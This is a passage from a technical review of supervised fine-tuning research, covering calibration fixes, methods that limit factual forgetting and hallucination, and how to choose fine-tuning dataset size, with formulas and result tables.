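Label smoothing changes the target that SFT aims for. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the correct token a probability of 1. Label smoothing takes a small share β of that target and spreads it evenly over all *K* possible tokens:

$$L_{\text{LS}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(1-\beta)\,q_k + \frac{\beta}{K}\right]\log p_k$$

Here *q*ₖ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, and *p*ₖ is the model's probability for token *k*. With β = 0.1 and four options, the loss is lowest when the correct option has a probability of 0.925 and the others have 0.025 each. Raising the correct option's probability above 0.925 now increases the loss.

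Huang and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with label smoothing at β = 0.1. Each cell gives the ECE on MMLU without smoothing, then with it:

| SFT dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 / 0.094 | 0.113 / 0.073 | 0.343 / 0.125 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.096 / 0.028 | 0.050 / 0.012 | 0.341 / 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 / 0.014 | 0.038 / 0.016 | 0.353 / 0.016 |

Accuracy on MMLU changed by about one percentage point at most. Smoothing helped much less in Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' narrow final layers and large vocabularies, which limit how far a model can raise one token's probability above the rest, leaving less overconfidence for smoothing to correct.

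Their theory doesn't explain why smoothing worked so well in Gemma 2 2B, which is also small and has an even larger vocabulary. They point out that Gemma 2 caps its token scores and argue that this lets it become overconfident. But by their formula, smaller scores should make it harder for the model to concentrate its probability on one token.

Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, applies this kind of correction only to examples that the model has already mastered:

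$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + I\,\alpha\,L_{\text{cal}}$$

*L*_CE is the ordinary SFT loss, *L*_cal is a penalty for overconfidence, such as label smoothing, and α sets the penalty's strength. The switch *I* is 1 when the loss on an example is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. During training, CogCalib updates the threshold to the loss value that best separates right answers from wrong ones on a small set of questions. This separation was about 99% accurate on multiple-choice tasks and 84% on open-ended ones. An example the model didn't know at first also triggers the penalty once the model has learned it, so CogCalib doesn't depend on sorting the data beforehand.

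The table compares CogCalib with ordinary SFT and with temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the model's token scores by a constant after training. All results are for Llama 3 8B, and this version of CogCalib uses label smoothing.

| Task | ECE, ordinary SFT | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CogCalib | Accuracy, SFT / CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 84.8% / 85.6% |
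| ARC-Challenge | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 | 81.4% / 81.6% |
| WinoGrande, small | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 | 78.0% / 80.1% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 | 84.5% / 84.5% |
| BoolQ | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 | 90.1% / 90.2% |

CogCalib improved calibration on every task without reducing accuracy, though the benefit was smaller on less familiar material. After training on OpenBookQA, expected calibration error (ECE) on psychology questions fell from 0.234 to 0.148, which is still a considerable gap between confidence and accuracy.

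Wang and colleagues also applied the penalty to every example, and accuracy on the trained task fell. Huang and colleagues saw almost no drop, but they tested general benchmarks instead of the material the model was learning. The penalty may slow the learning of new material without harming what the model already does well.

Temperature scaling can fail badly when the questions change. For a model trained on HotpotQA, it raised ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.127 to 0.407, because the constant had been chosen to suit HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues' use of the base model avoids this problem because it needs no correct answers for setup. They fed a fully tuned Olmo 2 7B model's answers to its base model and used the base model's token probabilities as the confidence. This lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.212 to 0.027, but on Natural Questions, a harder test, only from 0.440 to 0.230.

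The simplest correction changes only the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence percentages by an average of 0.18.

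## Can the harm be prevented without using less data?

Training methods can prevent most factual forgetting without discarding any examples. Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting from about 15 percentage points to 2 by penalising a model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Guessing is harder to prevent because the methods that reduce it most also make the model give less information. One of them made a model refuse to write half the biographies in a test.

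Stopping training early also limits forgetting, but mostly because training ends before the model has learned the new facts. A developer who wants to train for longer can change which facts are in the data, what the answers say, or how training updates the weights.

### Which facts to keep

To find out which facts are best to train on, Gekhman and colleagues built one training set from each of the four SliCK categories and a fifth set with the dataset's natural mix of categories. All five sets were the same size.

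| Training facts | Accuracy at early stopping | Accuracy after 50 epochs | MaybeKnown questions at early stopping | HighlyKnown questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 60.1% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 69.9% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 59.2% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 67.6% | 95.5% |

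MaybeKnown facts work better than HighlyKnown ones because they improve the model's answers to other questions it gets right only some of the time. WeaklyKnown facts are risky even though they count as Known. After 50 epochs of training on them, the model answered about a quarter of the HighlyKnown questions wrong.

A model trained on MaybeKnown facts alone scores almost the same as one trained on the natural mix if training stops early, and 1.4 percentage points higher after 50 epochs. That is a small improvement, given that sorting the facts requires sampling 170 answers per question and about three-quarters of the questions are then discarded.

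Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, tried to bring some of the discarded facts back. They used about 169,000 questions and two models, Qwen 2 7B and Llama 3 8B:

1. Fine-tune the model on MaybeKnown facts until test accuracy peaks.
2. Sort all the facts again using the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune it further, at half the learning rate, on the facts that are now MaybeKnown. Some of these were WeaklyKnown or Unknown at the start. To limit forgetting, mix in a random 20% of the facts that are now HighlyKnown.

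The second stage raised test accuracy from 32.98% to 33.80% for Qwen and from 39.16% to 39.59% for Llama. The team tried further rounds with Qwen, but these brought no further gain.

The paper also reports that the method increased the knowledge acquired by 24%, but this figure is based on training facts, not test answers. The first stage added 15,533 facts to Qwen's HighlyKnown category and the second added another 3,732, which is 24% of the first gain. The total number of HighlyKnown facts rose by 7.5%.

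SliCK relies on random samples, so some facts change category by chance. After the first stage, 10,439 facts had moved up from the two lowest categories. But 5,285 moved up when Li and colleagues sorted the facts twice with the untuned model, so chance could explain about half of the improvement. The first stage also caused real forgetting, as 3,192 HighlyKnown facts fell into the two lowest categories, and none fell that far when the untuned model was used for both sorts.

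*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) filters ordinary instruction data with a method called NOVA. NOVA has the model answer each prompt ten times and measures how well the answers agree. It then checks whether the training answer means the same as the most common of the ten. Training on the best 5–15% of examples reduced hallucinations in Llama 3 8B and 70B and largely preserved their ability to follow instructions.

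The benefit may not carry over to every model. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) reran NOVA with a different model to score the quality of the examples. Compared with ordinary SFT, NOVA raised the average score on three factual tests from 73.0 to 74.9 for Qwen 3 8B but lowered it from 71.5 to 67.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Two of those tests give the model retrieved passages, so they are weak evidence of what it can recall unaided.

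### Replacing the answers

A developer can keep every prompt and change only the answers that go beyond the model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tried the simplest version of this on the training set in which half the questions were Unknown, replacing the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know".

At the early-stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% of all questions, but its wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. After 50 epochs it still got 61.8% of its answers right, though it answered slightly fewer questions. The model can't learn new facts this way, because the training set no longer contains them.

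Long answers are harder to correct because they often mix known and unknown claims. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) developed a method for such answers, called UNIT, in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. OpenAI's GPT-4o splits each training answer into claims, and a score based on the base model's token probabilities estimates how uncertain the model is about each claim. The quarter of claims with the highest uncertainty count as unfamiliar, regardless of how much the model knows.

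Wu and colleagues first tried deleting the unfamiliar claims and having GPT-4o join the rest into a new answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 10% and 100% of LFRQA, a collection of long answers full of specialist detail. When they used the original answers, adding data reduced the share of true claims the model made from 56.5% to 50.2% in biographies and from 82.2% to 73.8% on WildHalu. When they deleted the unfamiliar claims, the share rose as the dataset grew.

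This is direct evidence that a larger dataset can help if its content suits the model. More data meant more training steps for both versions, so the extra steps alone can't explain the decline.

Deleting claims lowered the helpfulness ratings that GPT-4o gave the model's answers. However, GPT-4o had been told to ignore truthfulness, so a false detail could raise a rating as much as a true one.

The full UNIT method keeps the original answer and adds a list of its uncertain claims at the end. The fine-tuned model learns to write such a list after its own answers. The answers stayed about as truthful and helpful as before, but the lists were poor at separating false claims from true ones. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false claims listed and the share of true claims left off, was between 50.5% and 54.7%, where chance is 50%. Even the best cutoff for the uncertainty score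 would have reached only about 62%.

### Training on the model's own answers

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaces human answers in the SFT data with ones the base model wrote, but only for instructions that call for facts. It first prompts a model to identify these instructions. For each one, it shows the base model five similar instructions with human answers, then samples ten answers to the factual one.

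The idea came from an experiment in which Llama 2 7B wrote biographies. When it could look up information, 55.4% of its claims were correct, compared with 39.1% when it relied on memory. But training on the more accurate biographies produced a less accurate model, which scored 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for a model trained on the biographies written from memory. Both scored below the base model's 39.1%.

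Becker and colleagues found no benefit when they applied FLAME's SFT method to Qwen 3 4B and the OpenAssistant data. With this method, 34.0% of the model's biography claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after training on the human answers. FLAME's main result, a gain of 5.6 points on Llama 2 70B, came from SFT and preference training together, so it doesn't contradict this finding. A 70-billion-parameter model may also write more accurate training answers than a 4-billion-parameter one.

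Errors in the base model's answers are a likely reason for FLAME's poor result. Becker and colleagues also checked the answers against Wikipedia and rewrote them with only the supported claims, a method they call Evidence Rewrite. This raised support to 37.8%, or 42.3% when they also prompted the base model to expand its first answer before the check.

### Removing what the model can't recall

Becker and colleagues' other method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answers. It tests each factual claim with the ten-answer check they used to build their known and unknown training sets. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

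Most answers changed little. The method removed about a fifth of the factual claims, and the median rewritten answer kept 97% of its original length. One answer included the claim that groundhogs eat up to a pound of vegetation a day. The base model gave other figures, so the rewritten answer mentions only "a modest amount". Another answer identified a lyric as coming from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model attributed it to U2 every time, so the rewritten answer is a refusal.

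The test also removes some facts the model does know. For example, it removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but the questions also asked for the city, and it named the wrong city three times. About 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answers.

The table compares models that Becker and colleagues trained on different versions of the OpenAssistant answers. The counts of false claims are calculated from the other figures.

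| Training answers | Biographies refused, of 500 | Biography claims supported | Supported biography claims | False biography claims | WildHalu claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 | About 9,000 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | About 9,800 | 73.0% |
| UNIT, uncertain claims deleted | 3 | 45.1% | 5,043 | About 6,100 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 42.3% | 3,663 | About 5,000 | 80.1% |
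| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 | About 2,000 | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite removes more than three-quarters of the false claims, along with half of the supported ones. Deleting uncertain claims with UNIT removes only about a third of the false claims but almost none of the supported ones. UNIT is better for someone who wants as much correct information as possible, and Recall Rewrite is better for someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

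Much of Recall Rewrite's lead comes from refusals. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals in its training data from 302 to 100, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and support fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT. A stricter test for known claims raised support to 49.8% with about the same number of refusals, so removing unfamiliar claims also helps somewhat.

Many of the refusals were appropriate. The model declined 66% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 44% after ordinary SFT, and almost all the biographies it refused were ones that the ordinary model got badly wrong. But it also refused some answerable questions and 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of those 30 asked for creative writing, which needs few facts.

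Later preference training and reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. They raised the official OLMo 3 7B model's share of supported biography claims from 30.7% to 51.8%. Recall Rewrite reached 47.3% from the same base model, but it used different training data and produced fewer supported claims. Nobody has tested whether combining Recall Rewrite with this later training works better than either alone.

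### Staying close to an earlier copy

None of these changes to the data helps a developer who wants the model to learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation is designed for that case. They first fine-tuned the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on known and unknown facts together with the loss

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M}\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\tau}_{\text{copy},j}\,\|\,P^{\tau}_{\theta,j}\big)$$

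*L*_task is the ordinary SFT loss, and *M* is the set of token positions in the example. *P*_copy and *P*_θ are the next-token probabilities of the frozen copy and the model in training at position *j*. The team set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 1.

The temperature τ, set to 0.5, sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. This is the same as squaring each probability and rescaling them to sum to 1, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The penalty therefore concentrates on the frozen copy's most probable answers.

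The frozen copy hasn't learned the new facts, so the penalty works against learning them, but not strongly enough to stop it. Suppose the copy gives almost all its probability to one wrong answer and the rest to the new answer. If the fine-tuning loss and the penalty average over the same tokens, they balance when the new answer has a probability of about 0.63, so the model still gives the new answer.

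The table shows how self-distillation compares with other ways of limiting change in the smallest model, each at its best setting.

| Training method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (pulling all weights towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving weights away from an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC (a larger penalty on weights important for known facts) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
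| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |

Self-distillation kept accuracy within about 2 percentage points of its 93% peak. In the two larger models, it prevented about 80% of the forgetting. It also protected less secure knowledge. The smallest model ended at about 58% on MaybeKnown facts with self-distillation, compared with 43% without it.

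Limiting changes to the outputs clearly worked better than limiting changes to the weights. A follow-up experiment with invented places suggests that the advantage comes from preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers, where a new fact can displace an old one. When the penalty covered only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, forgetting was about 3 points, as low as with the full penalty. When it covered 76 random tokens instead, forgetting stayed at about 10 points, the same as in ordinary SFT.

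The method depends on saving the copy at the right time. A copy from before any fine-tuning slowed learning and gave the lowest accuracy on known facts, because it hadn't yet learned the question format. Copies from later epochs had already begun to forget.

### Blocking new facts

Training only the attention layers prevents forgetting because the model hardly learns the new facts. It still learned the task, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. This suits a developer who wants to teach a format or style and doesn't need the model to learn the facts in the examples.

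The attention layers don't seem special in this respect. Kaplan and colleagues also trained several smaller parts of the network, and the more new facts a part could learn, the more known ones the model forgot. For example, training one part of the feed-forward layers taught the model 24.2% of the new facts and left accuracy on known facts at 88.3%.

In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights still allowed enough learning to cause forgetting. Preventing it required training just one of the four kinds of weight matrix in the attention layers. Anyone using this method on a larger model would need to check how many new facts it is learning.

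### The test on Alpaca

Kaplan and colleagues also tried both methods on the Alpaca instruction data, without sorting it by familiarity. They tracked accuracy on held-out known facts after each epoch. They measured instruction-following with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares each answer with a reference answer.

| Training method | Base model | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | AlpacaEval at epoch 4 |
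|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 81.7% | 85.6% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 47.2% |

With ordinary SFT, accuracy first rose 4.8 points above the base model, probably as the model learned how to answer questions. It then fell 7.4 points from that peak, which erased the gain and left accuracy 2.6 points below the base model.

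Both figures are uncertain because the test had only 229 questions. A fall of 7.4 points equals 17 questions, and a fall of 2.6 points equals six. The peak is also the highest measurement in the three runs, so luck may have raised it.

Self-distillation finished 5.7 points (13 questions) ahead of ordinary SFT in factual accuracy, with no sign of worse instruction-following. But ordinary SFT had the highest factual accuracy of all at epoch 3, and a developer who stopped there would not have needed either remedy. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the team's instruction-following scores were best at epoch 4, by which time factual accuracy had dropped to 80.3%.

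### Replaying old data and correcting single tokens

Mixing in pretraining text limited forgetting in Bethune and colleagues' experiments. Kotha and Liang (2026) report in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that it can also improve performance on the new task. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on mathematics, code or instructions. In the best case, fine-tuning without the pretraining text would have needed 1.87 times as much new data to reach the same loss.

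The gains were smaller in 8-billion-parameter models. Replaying instruction data improved accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5%, and replaying general text improved answers to questions in Basque by 2%. These are gains on the new task, not measurements of forgetting, so they are a reason to try replay but don't show that it protects known facts. Replay also lengthens training. If a share ρ of the steps use old data, training on the same new data takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, or twice as many when half the steps are replay.

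Xu and colleagues' PRISM adjusts training more precisely, at the level of individual tokens. It marks the tokens in each training answer that state facts and gives each sentence a risk score for how poorly supported it is. The score also reflects the risk of any earlier sentences it relies on. For risky tokens, PRISM adds a penalty proportional to −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability for the training token. The penalty rises steeply as *p* approaches 1. It is meant to lower the model's confidence without changing its answer, so it applies only if the token is the model's first choice and would remain so after the correction.

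Compared with ordinary SFT, PRISM raised the average factual score by 0.5 points for Qwen 3 4B, 2.8 for Qwen 3 8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores come from the same three tests that Xu and colleagues used for NOVA, so PRISM's effect on closed-book answers is unknown.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Cost in coverage | Cost in computation | Effect on new knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only on MaybeKnown facts | Drops about three-quarters of the questions | 170 sampled answers per question | Leaves out Unknown facts |
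| Gradual Learning | Drops fewer questions | Sorting and training twice | Adds facts the model has begun to recall |
| NOVA | Drops 85–95% of examples | Ten sampled answers per prompt, plus scoring | Leaves out most unfamiliar content |
| "I don't know" for Unknown facts | Correct answers fall from 43.0% to 36.3% of questions | 170 sampled answers per question | Removes Unknown facts |
| FLAME | Little change in supported claims | Ten sampled answers per factual prompt | Limited to what the base model writes |
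| UNIT, uncertain claims deleted | Little change in supported claims, but lower helpfulness ratings | Splitting, scoring and rewriting every answer | Removes the most uncertain quarter of claims |
| Recall Rewrite | Half the supported biography claims | Ten sampled answers per factual claim, plus $44 in fees for 3,468 examples | Removes about a fifth of factual claims |
| Self-distillation | None found | Running a second copy of the model throughout training | 93.4% of new facts learned, against 94.6% |
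| Training only the attention layers | Slightly weaker instruction-following | None | About 1% of new facts learned |
| Replay | Not measured | 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps | Better results on the new task |
| PRISM | Not measured | Marking facts and scoring risk in every answer | Not measured |

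## How large should a fine-tuning dataset be, given these costs?

The right number of examples depends on what they teach and how much damage they do. Ten worked solutions can be enough to teach a capable model how to set out its answers, while a harder skill can keep improving over thousands of examples. The best-known results on small datasets often come from experiments that changed several things at once, so developers usually have to find the right size by testing.

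### When to stop adding examples

Let *G*(*N*) be the gain from training on *N* examples and *H*(*N*) the harm, both in the same unit, such as percentage points of accuracy. Another example is worth adding as long as it increases the gain by more than it increases the harm. The best size, *N*\*, is where the two increases are equal:

$$G'(N^*) = H'(N^*)$$

*G*′ and *H*′ are the increases in gain and harm from one more example. At this point the total gain is usually still well above the total harm. A developer who keeps adding data until the model is no better than it was before training has added far too much.

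The condition assumes that each new example helps less than the one before. If a model needs several hundred examples before it improves at all, applying the rule from the start would end the search too early. Someone also has to decide how much losing a point of old accuracy matters compared with gaining a point on the new task. Joshi and colleagues' joint score weights them equally, which won't suit every application.

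### A break-even mix, but no best size

The regression from the PaLM experiment can't produce these two curves, because Gekhman and colleagues kept every training set the same size and their formula uses shares of examples rather than counts. It predicts 44.2% accuracy for a model that has fitted Known facts and nothing else, whether it has fitted 100 of them or 100,000.

The formula does give a break-even mix. If the model has fitted every example and a share *u* of them is Unknown, the net effect on accuracy is

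$$7.3(1-u) - 8.3u = 7.3 - 15.6u$$

This is zero when *u* is about 0.47. Above that share of Unknown facts, the formula predicts lower accuracy than if the model had fitted nothing. For the relations that Gekhman and colleagues kept out of training, the coefficients give a break-even point of about 52%.

These figures are rough. After 50 epochs on the half-Unknown set, the model's accuracy was 38.8%, above the formula's starting value of 36.9%. A straight line between that 38.8% and the 25.8% for the all-Unknown set crosses 36.9% at about 57% Unknown.

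47% is not a safe allowance either, because each Unknown fact that the model fits lowers the predicted accuracy, starting with the first. The calculation also applies only when training continues until the model has fitted everything, which early stopping prevents.

### Two illustrative models

Finding the best dataset size requires assuming a shape for the gain curve. The two models here use invented gains for illustration, and both assume that every example does the same harm, *c*. A *c* of 0.0018 points per example is similar in scale to the forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' small language model, which lost about 15 points after training on 8,000 new facts.

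In one model, the gain levels off quickly:

$$G(N) = 10\,(1 - e^{-N/100}), \qquad N^* = 100\,\ln\frac{0.1}{c}$$

In the other, training reduces an initial loss in performance, and the remaining loss shrinks slowly as a power of *N*:

$$\text{remaining loss} = 10\,N^{-0.3}, \qquad N^* = \left(\frac{3}{c}\right)^{1/1.3}$$

Each formula for *N*\* comes from setting the benefit of one more example equal to *c*. That benefit is 0.1*e*^(−*N*/100) in the quick model and 3*N*^(−1.3) in the slow one.

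| Harm per example | Best size, quick gains | Best size, slow gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0018 points | 402 | About 300 |
| 0.00018 points | 632 | About 1,770 |

If a better training method cuts the harm to a tenth, the best dataset size grows by just over half in the quick model and almost sixfold in the slow one. In the quick model, the lower harm itself adds 0.65 points and the extra examples add only another 0.12. In the slow model, the two add about the same amount, 0.49 and 0.48 points. Reducing forgetting therefore justifies a larger dataset mainly when the model still has a lot to learn from it.

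A dataset can be somewhat larger or smaller than the best size given by the formulas with little loss. At the higher level of harm, using half or twice the best number of examples loses less than one point in either model. Using ten times the best number loses about 6.3 points in the quick model.

In practice, the harm probably varies. Kaplan and colleagues found that forgetting levelled off once the model had learned the new facts, and Dang and colleagues found that it depended heavily on which types of fact were new.

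### Formats, facts and skills

A model needs few examples to learn a format, so the gains from adding more level off early. This probably explains why performance peaked at 240 examples in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The peak comes from one setup, in which larger datasets always meant more training steps and the learning rate stayed at 0.00001. A different batch size, learning rate or task could move the peak.

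New facts are different because learning one rarely helps with another. If a company wants a model to recall its product codes, the thousandth code may be as useful as the first. If each fact brings the same gain and does the same harm, either all of them are worth teaching or none are.

The right dataset size then depends on what people will ask the model. Kaplan and colleagues' small model learned about 95% of its new facts, but its accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 15 points. If all errors are equally bad, this training is worthwhile only if more than about 14% of users' questions concern the new facts. With self-distillation, the model learned about 93% of the new facts and lost only about 2 points, so the threshold falls to roughly 2%. In this case, the training method matters more than the size of the dataset.

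Examples of a skill share something that a model can apply to new problems, so more examples can keep helping. When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of examples, the loss continued to fall, but more slowly than in the illustration. The decreases would correspond to power-law exponents of about 0.20 on one task and 0.08 on another, compared with 0.3 in the slow model.

### Tracing the claims about reasoning data

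Worked solutions to hard problems could teach a format, a skill or both. Yu, Guo and colleagues surveyed research on fine-tuning with such solutions in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (October 2026), and concluded that the structure and quality of the data matter more than the amount. They report that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough, citing the LIMO and s1 models, and that ten have worked in an extreme case. They also report that more data may hurt.

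The claim about ten examples comes from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-Math-7B, a base model already strong in mathematics, for 20 epochs on ten step-by-step solutions. They also tried solutions damaged in several ways. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Ten training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 37.8 |
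| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Solutions with shuffled steps | 52.4 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the answer | 46.7 |
| Final answers without reasoning | 8.3 |

A model can hardly learn mathematics from ten wrong solutions, so it probably had most of the ability already and learned to write out its steps. The same ten correct examples did little for Mistral 7B, a weaker model, or for much larger models that may already have seen many such solutions. The result shows how few examples can bring out an existing ability, but not how many are needed to teach a new one.

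Yang and colleagues then took between 2 and 2,500 examples from each of several collections of problems. The average score on four tests rose from 62.4 with two examples per collection to 65.3 with ten. With larger sets, it fluctuated and never exceeded 64.2. If the team kept to its usual 20 epochs, training on the largest set took 250 times as many steps as training on the set with ten examples per collection. The plateau might mean that the model had nothing to learn from the extra examples, or that the harm from longer training offset their benefit.

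The quality of the solutions could also explain it. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B for 16 epochs on mathematics solutions from either an 8-billion-parameter model or a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% with the larger model's solutions, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with the smaller model's.

In these experiments, models trained on solutions with wrong final answers also did about as well on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions as models trained on correct solutions, and sometimes better. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more useful. Either way, a wrong final answer in a worked solution seems to do less harm than a false fact in a short factual answer.

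### How the best size changes with the model

The team's main experiment, which used a broader set of worked solutions, provides better evidence about dataset size because it held the number of updates at 51,200. The table shows average accuracy on two competition mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test.

| Examples × epochs | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
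| 12,800 × 4 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 6,400 × 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 × 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 × 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 × 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The best size was 6,400 examples for the smallest model and 3,200 for Qwen 3 8B. For Olmo, anything from 400 to 3,200 worked about equally well. These results are for a fixed amount of training, so 51,200 examples might not be worse if the model could make many passes over them.

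Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate using the single pass over 51,200 examples, then used it for all the other dataset sizes. This should have favoured the largest dataset, which makes its poor result more convincing. But the steep decline in Qwen 3 4B at 128 epochs might be smaller with a learning rate chosen for that run.

Improvement generally stopped once a model predicted nearly every token of its training solutions correctly, and the team suggests using that point to decide when to stop adding epochs. This is risky for data full of unfamiliar facts, because Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the model memorised such facts. A developer with mixed data may need many passes over the worked solutions and few over the facts.

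Developers who use small datasets tend to train on them for several epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues note that LIMO's developers trained for 15 epochs and s1's for five. The number of examples alone is therefore a poor measure of how much training such models had.

### Did more data make the models worse?

The survey cites *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that more data can hurt. That paper fine-tuned models that answer questions about images. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, wrote the training solutions from descriptions of the images. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-VL averaged 31.8 on six reasoning tests before this training, 21.6 after training on 25,000 examples, and 12.7 after training on 126,000. Across four models, scores fell on average by 32% of their original value with the smaller set and 47% with the larger one.

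The two sets differed in content as well as size. Chen and colleagues built the smaller one by choosing the examples whose answers were hardest for two models to predict. Training also took 190 steps on the smaller set and 985 on the larger. The tests limited each response to 800 tokens, so a model that had learned to reason at length might have reached the limit before giving its answer.

The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell 10 points even with the smaller set, so the experiment is better evidence that this kind of data was harmful than that there was too much of it. Yu and colleagues' earlier study of such models, which the survey also cites, found that the amount of data had fairly little effect on performance.

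The gain from SFT can also level off at different points for different tasks. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), SFT quickly raised scores on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, by 5.5% as the model adapted to the answer format. Scores on MIMIC, the main target, rose by only 3.3% before levelling off. Reinforcement learning raised them by 9.8%, so the model was capable of more than SFT achieved. More examples of the same kind might not have helped.

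Yu and colleagues warn that many findings about reasoning data are correlations that other differences could explain. They also point to evidence that early SFT checkpoints make better starting points for reinforcement learning. If more training will follow, the dataset that scores best right after SFT may be larger than the one that produces the best final model.

### A procedure for finding the size

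A developer can estimate the best size for a particular model and task with a modest set of experiments:

1. **Test what the base model knows.** Running SliCK on a random sample of 500 training facts takes 85,000 short answers and estimates the Unknown share to within about 4 percentage points. The check should cover each type of fact, because a type that is entirely new can do much more harm than its share suggests.
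2. **Hold out known facts.** These should include facts of the same types as the training data and some of other types. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about 2 points.
3. **Vary examples and steps separately.** Each smaller set should be part of the next larger one, as in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment, so that the larger set only adds examples.
4. **Retune the learning rate for every combination.** A rate that suits one size can make another look harmful.
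5. **Track the task score, forgetting and calibration together.** It also helps to count how often the model answers questions that it can't get right, since accuracy doesn't reveal extra guessing.

With a batch size of 16, six combinations would separate the effects of examples and steps. The entries give the number of epochs.

| Examples | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 | 64 |
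| 2,000 | 4 | 16 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 4 |

Comparing rows within a column shows the effect of adding examples at a fixed number of steps, and comparing columns within a row shows the effect of training for more steps on the same examples. Both comparisons also change how many times the model sees each example. Comparing 2,000 with 8,000 examples at four epochs each, or 500 with 2,000 at 16 epochs each, keeps that repetition constant.

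Joshi and colleagues found a shortcut that reduces the work of tuning the learning rate six times. They start with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range. If scores on earlier abilities fall by more than 2 points on average, they try a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. When no rates remain to try, they take the run with the best joint score and check whether a larger batch size improves that score.

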